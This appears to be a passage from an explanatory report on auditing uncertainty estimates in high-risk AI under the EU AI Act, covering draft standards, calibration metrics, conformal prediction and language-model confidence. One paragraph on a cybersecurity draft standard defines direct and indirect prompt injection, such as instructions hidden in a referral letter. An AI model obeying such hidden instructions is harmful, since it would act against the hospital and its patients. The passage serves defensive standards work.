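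The problem is real but seems narrow. Training five copies pushes a model over the threshold only if one copy takes between 2 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. Another popular method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single trained network 10 to 50 times with random parts switched off. Nearly all of its extra computation happens when the model is in use, and the threshold counts only training. Some single-network methods add about 10% more computation, which matters only for models already above roughly 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and these methods don't suit every task. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova mostly discuss models that they say are already over the threshold, so more computation would not change those models' status.

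A provider in this narrow range may try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation. It could also argue that four extra copies trained only to measure uncertainty fall outside Recital 111, which counts computation meant to enhance a model's capabilities. The cost of running the models is probably a bigger deterrent than the legal rules on training, because using five models for every answer, or running one model up to fifty times, multiplies the cost and energy use accordingly.

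### Who checks compliance?

For most of the listed uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the same company builds the system, decides whether detecting attacks is "appropriate" and signs the declaration that the system complies.

Providers of biometric systems may choose internal assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body. For products, the assessment follows the law on that product, with the AI requirements added. The hospital's vendor would normally be assessed by a notified body for medical devices, which must examine the log and the defences against attack as well as the clinical evidence.

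The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, addresses some of the same matters through non-binding recommendations. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) includes data poisoning, model evasion and performance drift among the threats that device makers should consider.

### What a harmonised standard would add

Words like "appropriate" are hard to audit, so the EU supplements them with harmonised standards, which are voluntary. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a system that meets it is presumed to conform with the legal requirements the standard covers. A vendor could then show that it followed specific steps rather than argue about what "appropriate" means.

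The European Commission has asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. One series, EN 18229, responds to five items in the request. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, lists them as record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Uncertainty quantification is not a separate item, so if the series covers it, it will have to do so under one of these five, most naturally accuracy or transparency.

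In 2025 the Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards" for the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The first to appear, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced in 2026, covers quality management under Article 17. It deals with how a company runs its AI work, so none of the three controls is its main subject. Publication doesn't create the presumption of conformity, which requires citation in the Official Journal.

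### Why part 2 no longer covers accuracy

The committee has renumbered its series of standards, so anyone who looks up the one on accuracy and robustness is likely to find the wrong document. In February 2026 the series had two parts. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2 as covering accuracy and robustness. By March the Serbian standards institute had an entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for a part 3 on transparency and human oversight, which left part 1 with logging. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's government, listed part 2 as transparency and part 3 as human oversight alone.

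On 4 August 2026, the German standards body DIN recorded the start of two projects to cover accuracy and robustness, which had lost their place in prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a draft). Part 4, on accuracy, appears in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and part 5, on robustness, has a separate DIN entry. Part 2 has kept its old project number, and DIN still lists it as "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary mentions only transparency. A reference to "prEN 18229-2" from early 2026 therefore means accuracy and robustness, while one from July or later most likely means transparency. An audit report should give the title and date as well as the number.

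The table shows where each document stood in early October 2026.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Final European draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft entered enquiry on 28 May 2026; forecast publication 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development; DIN dates its draft edition January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft out; German public enquiry until 7 October 2026 |
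| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft of May 2026 in enquiry |
| ISO/IEC TS 25223 | Uncertainty quantification | Registered in August 2024; at the same stage in May 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |

Standards are generally further along where the legal duties are stronger. Logging has two advanced drafts, one international and one European. Europe plans to adopt the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, and ETUC expected it to support Article 12 at least in part, if the Commission approves. Portail Qualité still counted it as under development in July, whereas DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) refers to a 2026 international edition. The European draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970 and on the standards for quality management and risk management, so a provider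 can't fully apply it until those are ready too.

Standardization is furthest behind on uncertainty quantification. ISO/IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* is meant to define the terminology and set requirements for methods at every stage of a system's life. It will be a technical specification, which is less formal than a full standard, and it is not part of the EN 18229 series. Germany already has its own specification, DIN SPEC 92005, but it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act either.

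### The drafts on transparency and cybersecurity

According to its two-sentence public summary, part 2 will cover terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for transparency in any sector. The summary does not mention confidence scores. Part 2 would be the natural place for a rule that vendors explain what an 80% confidence score means, but the summary does not commit the committee to including one.

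The public preview of the cybersecurity draft is more informative. Its table of contents lists separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling adversarial attacks. A later chapter covers testing, including how to identify the relevant attacks, design the tests and set acceptance criteria. One clause covers assumptions about what the attacker knows, which is promising because a test against an attacker who knows nothing about the hospital's input check is far easier to pass than one against an adaptive attacker. The value of the testing chapter will depend largely on how demanding this clause is.

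The draft also covers attacks on language models. It defines direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives instructions to the system, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides them in material the system will read later, like the referral letter. But it covers threats to generative models in a single clause of about a page, with no separate headings for prevention or detection, while data poisoning has five headings.

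The draft also doesn't cover the toddler's X-ray, because it deals with attempts by malicious third parties, and a nurse who sends a child's image to the wrong system is not attacking it. That case belongs under robustness, where the new project has not yet produced a public draft. The hospital's auditor therefore has no draft standard for detecting unsuitable inputs sent by accident, though accidents are probably far more common than attacks in a radiology department.

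### Auditing without finished standards

Until the standards exist, an auditor has to judge a system against the wording of the Act. Suppose the vendor claims 94% accuracy and a calibration gap of 5 percentage points. Article 15 requires accuracy to be "appropriate" but gives no figure, and no article mentions calibration. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the same test results, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

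The auditor can take a criterion from the catalogues, such as the German table that pairs each kind of unsuitable input with a fallback, or the Austrian rule that a statistical test must confirm the required performance. These are sensible ways to decide what "appropriate" means, provided that the auditor states in the report which criterion was used and doesn't present it as the law. The auditor can also use the draft standards, but with more caution, because each carries a warning that it is subject to change. The warning is justified, since the quality management draft failed its vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC, before a final version appeared later that year.

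Europe plans to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI, but ETUC notes that it is not meant to become a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

Little time remains to finish the standards on accuracy and robustness. The logging draft went to enquiry in May 2026 and is forecast to be published a year later. If parts 4 and 5 also take a year, their drafts have to reach enquiry by about December 2026 to be published by December 2027, when the duties for listed uses begin. Citation in the Official Journal would take additional time. A faster schedule is possible, since the quality management standard was published about half a year after its enquiry ended. The committee also had a working draft on accuracy and robustness early in 2026, which may save it some work. The standards are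 more likely to be ready in time for the hospital's system, which has a deadline of August 2028.

The committee is writing the EN 18229 series for every sector, so it is unlikely to specify how often an X-ray system may be wrong or whether the fallback should start at 80%. It is more likely to require the vendor to choose such figures, justify them and test against them. Auditors would then have a common procedure, but they would still have to decide, as under the German catalogue, whether the vendor's targets are strict enough.

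## How is uncertainty estimated, and how can an auditor check it?

An auditor needs to know how a vendor produces its confidence figure to judge whether the vendor's calibration target is strict enough. The 64% for the hospital's bedside image could come from one network, from the average of five networks that disagree, or from a correction that the vendor applied afterwards. The radiologist sees the same number in all three cases, but it can be wrong for different reasons in each.

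### Uncertainty in the data and in the model

Some images are hard for anyone to read. If the patient moved, a fold of skin can look just like the edge of a collapsed lung, and more training won't help a model tell the two apart. Researchers call this data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from gaps in what the model has learned. For example, a model may misread a sharp image of a patient with an unusually curved spine because the vendor had only three similar images to train it on.

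The two parts of the uncertainty have different remedies. A radiographer can retake a blurred image, but only the vendor can collect more images of curved spines. Kulaga, in *Wie sicher ist sich die künstliche Intelligenz?*, an introduction from the German company IABG, suggests that the total uncertainty may be enough for safety monitoring, where its source perhaps doesn't matter. That seems right for the hospital's fallback rule, because the radiologist should open the image either way. But a vendor who wants to know what to fix needs a separate estimate of each part.

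### Softmax confidence

The simplest confidence figure comes from the network itself. For each possible label k, the network computes a raw score z_k, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j).

If "routine" scores 2.2 and "urgent" scores 0, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the system labels the image "routine" with a confidence of 0.90. This calculation doesn't compare the 0.90 with how often such labels are right. The formula also always divides 100% between the two labels, even if the image shows a toddler or a foot.

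Training can make a network's confidence estimates worse. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident about them. They saw this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. A vendor who stops training when accuracy is highest may therefore ship an overconfident model.

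### Ensembles and dropout

Softmax mostly captures data uncertainty, according to *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022). To estimate model uncertainty, developers compare several versions of the model. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed doing this with an ensemble of copies, each trained from different random starting values. The confidence figure is the average of their probabilities.

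Suppose five copies give the bedside image probabilities of 95%, 90%, 55%, 50% and 30% for "routine". The average is 64%. It would also be 64% if all five copies had given exactly that figure. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, can tell these cases apart:

H = −Σ p ln p.

With two labels, the entropy H is 0 when one label has all the probability and 0.69 when each has half. The entropy of the 64% average is 0.65. The copies that disagree have an average entropy of 0.50. The difference of 0.15 measures their disagreement, and therefore the model uncertainty. When all five copies give 64%, the difference is zero and all the uncertainty comes from the data. An auditor can't tell these two cases apart if the log keeps only the average probability.

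Agreement among the copies is limited evidence that they are right, because they all learned from the same labelled images. If the vendor's doctors consistently mislabelled one condition, all five copies would probably learn the mistake and agree on it.

Monte Carlo dropout avoids training five copies by running one network many times with random parts switched off. Developers normally switch parts off only during training, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. In this method they also do it when using the trained network, and take the spread of the answers as the estimate of uncertainty. The spread depends on what share of the network the developer chooses to switch off. If the share is tiny, the runs will nearly agree whatever the image shows. An auditor should ask how the vendor chose the share, and shouldn't treat the spread as a probability of error until a test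 has shown that it behaves like one.

### Three ways to score a confidence figure

The expected calibration error (ECE), which the German catalogue suggests as a metric, sorts test cases into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where n is the number of cases, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc is the share of those that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose an auditor tests 100 images. The system gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right (80%). It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right (60%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

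The vendor could reduce the ECE to zero on this test by giving every image a confidence of 0.72, because the system got 72 of the 100 images right. The system would then be useless to the hospital, because every image would fall below the 80% threshold and go to the radiologist. Sicking and colleagues advise developers to check whether a system could "hack" an acceptance criterion, which means meeting it without serving its purpose, and a limit on ECE alone can be hacked in this way.

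Two other metrics give credit for separating right answers from wrong ones. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on the probability that the system gave to the correct label, and the Brier score on the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Averaged over n cases, they are:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ(correct label)

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the stated confidence in case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong. Some versions of the Brier score add up the squared gaps for every possible label, which doubles the score when there are two labels, so an auditor should check which version a vendor used. Lower is better for all three metrics. The table compares the original system, the trick, and a proper correction that changes the 0.9 to 0.8 and leaves the 0.6 alone.

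| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 for 60 images, 0.6 for 40 | 0.060 | 0.198 | 0.596 |
| 0.72 for all 100 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.593 |
| 0.8 for 60 images, 0.6 for 40 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.569 |

The proper correction does best on both of the other metrics, but the trick scores slightly worse than the original system on the Brier score and slightly better on NLL. This is because the original system made 12 errors at 0.9 confidence, and NLL weights confident errors very heavily. A vendor who picks the metric after seeing the results can pick the winner, so an auditor should insist that the metric be chosen beforehand. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, lists uncertainty quantification among the basic characteristics to test in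 nearly all AI systems and says that agreed metrics exist for many of these characteristics. For uncertainty, people who agree on the formulas may still disagree about which system is better.

Opposite errors in different groups can also cancel out in the ECE. Suppose the system gives 50 ordinary images and 50 bedside images a confidence of 0.8, and gets 45 of the ordinary ones and 35 of the bedside ones right. It is right on 80 of the 100 images, so the ECE is zero. But the system is underconfident on ordinary images (90% right) and overconfident on bedside images (70% right). All 100 images meet the hospital's threshold, so 15 bedside patients get a wrong label and no immediate second look. The maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues describe for high-risk uses, is the largest gap in any bin instead of the average. It is also zero here, because all 100 images are in the same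 bin.

Small samples cause the opposite problem by making a well-calibrated system look poorly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 20 images a confidence of 0.8, the share it gets right will differ from 80% by about 7 percentage points on average, by chance. With 200 images, the average gap is about 2 points. ECE adds up the gaps without regard to sign, so chance errors in different bins don't cancel out. The result therefore depends on how many bins the vendor used, and an ECE means little without the number of cases and bins.

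### Correcting the figure afterwards

Developers can often repair calibration without retraining the model, for example by temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number T before the softmax step. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that developers choose the T that makes the correct labels of held-out cases most probable, which is the same as minimising NLL. When T is above 1, the probabilities move towards an even split across the labels. The label with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

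Guo and colleagues tested this on image and text classifiers. Before correction, the ECE was typically between 4% and 10%, and it was 16.5% for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling reduced that to 1.3%. More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which fits thousands of parameters, raised the same network's ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted a small held-out set. Temperature scaling's results are strong for a method that takes so little computation, but Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out and test cases came from the same distribution. The hospital's images may change after installation.

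A single value of T can't correct every pattern of error. In the 100-image example, a T of about 1.6 would lower the overconfident 0.9 to 0.8, but it would also lower the 0.6, which was already right, to 0.56. Histogram binning would suit this case better because it replaces the confidence in each bin with the share of right answers in that bin of the held-out data. Whichever correction the vendor uses, the auditor has to test the result on other cases, because a correction that copies each bin's accuracy will look perfect on the data used to fit it.

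A correction also changes the radiologists' workload. If the vendor applies a T of 2, an image at 90% drops to 75%, which is below the hospital's threshold. The radiologists may then get far more images, although the model hasn't changed. The hospital therefore has to review its threshold whenever the vendor recalibrates.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the confidence figure with a set of labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the recipe. The developer takes n labelled calibration cases that the model hasn't seen and scores each one, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong. With a permitted error rate α, the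 cutoff is the score at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when the scores are in order from smallest to largest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, the position is 100 × 0.9, so the developer takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set. The bedside image, at 64% "routine" and 36% "urgent", gets both labels, so the hospital can see that the prediction is uncertain. An image at 90% "routine" gets only that label.

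The sets contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on average if the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old ones. This means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely, as if someone had shuffled them. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however good or bad the model is. If no two scores are equal, coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct label) is also at most 91% on average. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) lists exchangeability as the usual assumption behind such guarantees. That assumption could fail in a winter with many more bedside images.

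For a poor model, the guarantee holds because the sets get bigger. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that they can become infinite when the output is a number rather than a label. In the hospital, a poor model would put both labels in most sets, which would reflect its uncertainty but save nobody any work. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that developers can't control the size of the sets in advance, and proposes fixing a maximum size and estimating the resulting coverage. This approach might suit a radiology department that can read only a limited number of extra images a night.

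More serious problems arise because the guarantee is only an average over all kinds of cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that always covers a group making up 90% of people and never covers the other 10%, which still gives 90% coverage. If a tenth of the hospital's images come from the bedside, the system could be wrong about every one of them and still meet its guarantee. If only one image in ten is urgent, it could also meet the guarantee without ever including "urgent" in a set. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input without further assumptions. Developers can calibrate separately for each group or label, but they need enough cases of each.

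The guarantee also does not apply specifically to the images on which the hospital relies on the system. Suppose 50 of 100 images get both labels and 50 get one. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so if 10 of the single-label sets are wrong, coverage is still 90%. But the hospital sends the images with both labels to a radiologist and acts on the system's label for the rest, where the error rate is 20%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring coverage separately for each set size, which would reveal this error rate. For a system with two possible labels, this seems to be the most important check on a conformal method.

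Finally, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the vendor might have drawn, but the vendor draws only one. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% target error rate, true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, so it will be between about 85% and 94% for nine in ten such samples. Nearly half of vendors who follow the method exactly will end up below 90%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) finds, in a similar example with 100 calibration cases, that the average guarantee is a poor guide to what a particular system will achieve. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage of 88% to 92%. An auditor who reads "guaranteed 90% coverage" should therefore ask how many calibration cases were used, and then measure coverage on new cases.

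### Uncertainty in language models

Language models need different methods, because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose the model that processes the hospital's referral letters must identify which lung a letter describes as affected.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, so longer answers get lower figures, and many developers average over the tokens instead. More seriously, the figure measures confidence in a particular wording. If the model gives 45% to "the left lung" and 45% to "the lung on the left", each answer looks doubtful, although 90% of the probability is on the same meaning. This method requires the token probabilities. Anyone who runs the model can get them, but a hospital that uses a commercial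 service can get them only if the provider shares them.

Asking the model to state its confidence requires no special access, since it can write "90% sure" after its answer. However, the model generates that number like any other text, and nothing in the method makes it match how often the model is right. The number may also change if someone rewords the request. An auditor should therefore test it with the exact prompt the hospital uses, and again after the prompt or the model changes.

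Semantic entropy measures whether repeated answers agree in meaning. The developer puts the same question to the model several times, with its random choice of words left on. A second model, or the same one, then judges whether each pair of answers implies each other, and the developer groups the answers accordingly. If seven out of ten answers mean "left", two mean "right" and one means "not stated", the entropy of the groups is

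−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80.

Ten differently worded answers that all mean "left" would score 0, whereas comparing only their wording would give 2.3, the highest possible score for ten answers. To count groups this way, an auditor needs only the text of the answers and permission to ask repeatedly, though a refined version also weights the answers by their token probabilities. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them adds more. The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

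An entropy of 0.80 isn't a probability of being wrong, so an auditor can't put it directly into the ECE formula. The developer can first use held-out cases to measure how often answers at each level of entropy are right. The auditor could instead skip calibration and check how many errors the hospital avoids by referring high-entropy answers to a person.

### How an auditor can test all this

The first task is to turn a general aim into a testable requirement. Sicking and colleagues recommend starting from what the application needs, such as a factory that automates as much of its quality inspection as possible while letting through fewer than 1 defective product in 10,000. This is a much better requirement than "the ECE must be below 5%" because it specifies the harm to limit and the work to save. However, it requires a large test. Showing that the defect rate is below 1 in 10,000 at the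 usual 5% significance level would take about 30,000 products, even if none were defective.

For the hospital, the auditor should fix the model version, the correction, the threshold and the metrics before looking at any results. The vendor must not have used the test images to train the model, fit the temperature or choose the threshold, and no patient in the test images should also appear in the data used for those steps. The test images should come from the hospital's own machines, with correct labels from radiologists who haven't seen the system's answers.

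The auditor then compares confidence with accuracy in each group that matters, such as bedside images, images of older patients and images that are truly urgent. The auditor needs about 250 images per group to estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within 5 percentage points. Fifty images are enough to detect only large differences, such as the earlier gap between 45 and 35 right out of 50, which chance alone would produce only once or twice in a hundred tests. Images near the 80% threshold deserve extra attention, because a small error in confidence there changes whether anyone opens them. The auditor can sample more of these images, as long as the overall results correct for this.

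The most useful result for the hospital is probably a table showing how many errors remain for each share of images sent to a radiologist. The figures here are invented, for a test of 1,000 images of which the system gets 94% right.

| Threshold | Images to the radiologist | Images left to the system | Wrong labels among these | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
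| 70% | 40 | 960 | 45 | 4.7% |
| 80% | 100 | 900 | 31 | 3.4% |
| 90% | 220 | 780 | 14 | 1.8% |

The error rate falls as the hospital hands over more images, so the confidence figure is useful. If it were worthless, the rate would stay near 6%. The table also shows how much work each improvement adds for the radiologists. At 10,000 images a month, raising the threshold from 80% to 90% would prevent about 170 wrong labels and send them another 1,200 images, or about seven for each error found. Before deciding whether that is worthwhile, the hospital should find out how many of the wrong labels are urgent images marked "routine", since these cause most of the harm. The auditor should also state how precise the results are, since 31 errors in 900 images are compatible with a true error rate between about 2.4% and 4.9%.

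The last test is whether the fallback activates. The German catalogue already calls for developers to trigger it under real conditions, but a single image at 64% isn't a thorough test. An auditor could submit images just below and just above 80%, and one whose confidence figure is missing because part of the software has crashed. A program that compares a missing value with 80% may well treat the image as safe. If the hospital uses conformal sets, the auditor should include an empty set, which the basic recipe can produce when no label reaches the cutoff. In every case, somebody should check that the image appeared on the radiologist's screen, because a log entry might record only that the software tried to send it.

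### What DIN SPEC 92005 adds

DIN published DIN SPEC 92005 in March 2024 as a free document of 46 pages on uncertainty quantification in machine learning. IABG initiated the work, and a consortium of experts wrote it. Most of the document covers terminology, sources of uncertainty, methods and applications, so it is partly a textbook. The requirements and recommendations are in clause 7, and the table of contents of DIN SPEC 92005 lists twelve headings for them:

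- system dependencies, situation awareness, sources, factors, separation of concerns and agnosticism
- statistical confidence, calibration and overconfidence
- whether people can understand the results, whether they can understand the method, and system integration

This list is broader than the one in either audit catalogue. It has a separate heading for overconfidence beside calibration, which makes sense because overconfidence and underconfidence have different consequences. In Kulaga's example of a parking garage that reads number plates, an underconfident system annoys drivers by printing unnecessary tickets, whereas an overconfident one charges the wrong car. The list also sensibly separates understanding the result from understanding the method, since a radiologist needs to know what 64% means for the patient but not how dropout works.

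One annex lists common calibration metrics and correction methods, and another works through two use cases, a landing drone and traffic sign recognition. The traffic sign case uses an uncertainty wrapper, one of the approaches highlighted in the summary by Fraunhofer IESE, the research institute that provided the consortium's deputy chairman. A wrapper does not change the model. It uses a decision tree to estimate the risk of error from the circumstances. For the hospital, the tree might split images by whether they came from a portable machine and then by whether they were blurred. Each branch would give the error rate that the vendor measured in those circumstances, preferably with a margin for small samples. If the model was wrong on 15 of 50 bedside images, a wrapper with such a margin would report a risk of up to about 42% instead of 30%. This could reveal the overconfidence on bedside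 images that the pooled ECE hid.

DIN SPEC 92005 is limited mainly by its scope. It does not specify uncertainty criteria for safety functions or health protection, such as detecting people in a hazardous area, and it excludes assistance systems. An auditor therefore can't use it to decide whether the hospital's 80% threshold is high enough. It is more useful as a list of topics that the vendor's documentation should cover.

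ISO/IEC's proposal for an international specification follows nearly the same outline as the German document, from terminology in clause 3 to requirements in clause 7. The stated reason for the new specification is that the nine related standards and drafts it lists don't consider uncertainty quantification in detail. Anyone preparing for the international specification could reasonably start with the German document.

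### Can an auditor give uncertainty a score?

A maturity model would go further and grade a system on a scale. Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, propose one for AI systems with a physical presence, such as drones and vehicles. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US government. Their framework would assess each characteristic of trustworthiness at each stage of development, with stated evidence for every level. They illustrate the levels with a notional scale for robustness:

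| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Limited, informal testing |
| 2 | Documented test scenarios that cover the identified operating conditions |
| 3 | Systematic testing that measurements guide, with quantified limits on performance |
| 4 | Statistical guarantees, such as conformal prediction, validated across the operating domain, with monitoring in use |
| 5 | Mathematical proofs about the whole system |

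Uncertainty quantification is their main example of a measurement that could support such levels, and they test it on a system that detects drones in images. They mostly use ensembles to find the synthetic images on which the detector is uncertain, then generate more images like these, retrain the detector and measure its uncertainty again. In their preliminary results, the detector was less likely to be right when its uncertainty was high.

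Darling and colleagues don't give the detector any maturity scores, including for uncertainty. They publish no figures for the link between uncertainty and error, and they leave open what level of uncertainty should trigger an alert. They ask how anyone could translate high uncertainty "in forested terrain at dusk" into a score. The case therefore supports the claim that ensemble uncertainty carries some information about errors, but it doesn't show that the grading works.

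If developers retrain a detector on the kinds of image that made it uncertain, its uncertainty about them will probably fall, but it may fall even where the detector is still wrong. An auditor would therefore have to check for improvement by counting errors on separate, real images. The auditor would also need real images for level 4, because a conformal guarantee calibrated on synthetic images of drones covers real ones only if the two are exchangeable.

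## Do uncertainty estimates hold up in use?

When the inputs change, a system's stated confidence is usually too high, and none of the methods in the previous section reliably prevents this.

### When the inputs change

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made what they believed was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test images (16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each). They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online adverts, after replacing some of its input values with random ones. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the distorted versions met or exceeded.

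| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Adverts, median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax, uncorrected | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images. On distorted images it was still better than no scaling, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was at least 18 points for a quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions. On the adverts it made calibration worse. These results aren't surprising, since developers fit the temperature only on familiar data. Ensembles did best on the images, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or heavy distortion,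 so the ensemble's advantage probably comes from averaging several networks rather than from its size.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests satellite image classifiers on pictures with simulated cloud. At the third level of cloud, one model had an ECE of 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after it. Ensembles helped only partly. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) studies the detection of objects around a car. When the researchers corrupted the sensor data, corrected confidence figures were only slightly better than uncorrected ones. Corrections that also took account of how densely the known data covered similar cases did better. A new training method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had a lower ECE than most of its competitors at every level of distortion. These improvements don't justify a vendor skipping a test on the hospital's own images.

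Conformal prediction has a mathematical guarantee, but it requires old and new cases to be exchangeable. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, including when this condition fails. Each method had to give a range that contains the true number 95% of the time. On familiar data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under severe shift, such as training on a power plant's cooler hours and testing on the hottest quarter, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a range.

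Milder shifts did less damage on average, but the worst-covered group was 5 to 10 points below the mean. Some methods kept their coverage by giving ranges twice as wide as the whole spread of the data, which are useless to an engineer. Lawal and colleagues also found no method that was consistently best under severe shift. They could easily have missed one with only seven datasets, but their result is a good reason not to assume that ensembles will do best everywhere because they did best on blurred photographs. Tuning didn't help either, since improvements that developers could measure on familiar data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under severe shift.

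The twelfth method, a form of weighted conformal prediction, is meant to repair the guarantee. It gives each calibration case a weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which is how much more common such inputs have become. If bedside images rise from a tenth of the hospital's total to a third, each bedside calibration image gets a weight of 3.33 and every other image gets 0.74. The result then depends heavily on a few images. The effective sample size is

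(Σw)² / Σw²,

so 100 calibration images, ten of them from the bedside, are worth only about 62. For a toddler's X-ray, the vendor has no similar calibration images at all. The method should then decline to narrow the answer down, which for the hospital's system means returning both labels.

The repair mostly worked by abstaining. Under severe shift, the weighted method kept coverage close to 95% on the cases it answered, but it abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets where the new inputs lay entirely outside the old range. Only 67% of the few predictions it made for old concrete were covered. The method also can't detect concept drift. When winter weather and ageing changed how an air-quality sensor responded, its readings still looked ordinary, and reweighting the inputs can't correct for that. Abstaining so often is sensible when the data are unlike any the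 system has been fitted to, but a radiology department that bought the system to save work would get almost none of that benefit.

### How well do language models state their confidence?

Researchers usually ask a language model to state its confidence as a number, then compare that number with the share of its answers that are right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this for 11 models and six sets of questions in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

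To separate difficulty from subject matter, the researchers asked each model to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age will die, and to give the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from US life tables. For guesses within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34%, while the true figure was just under 10%.

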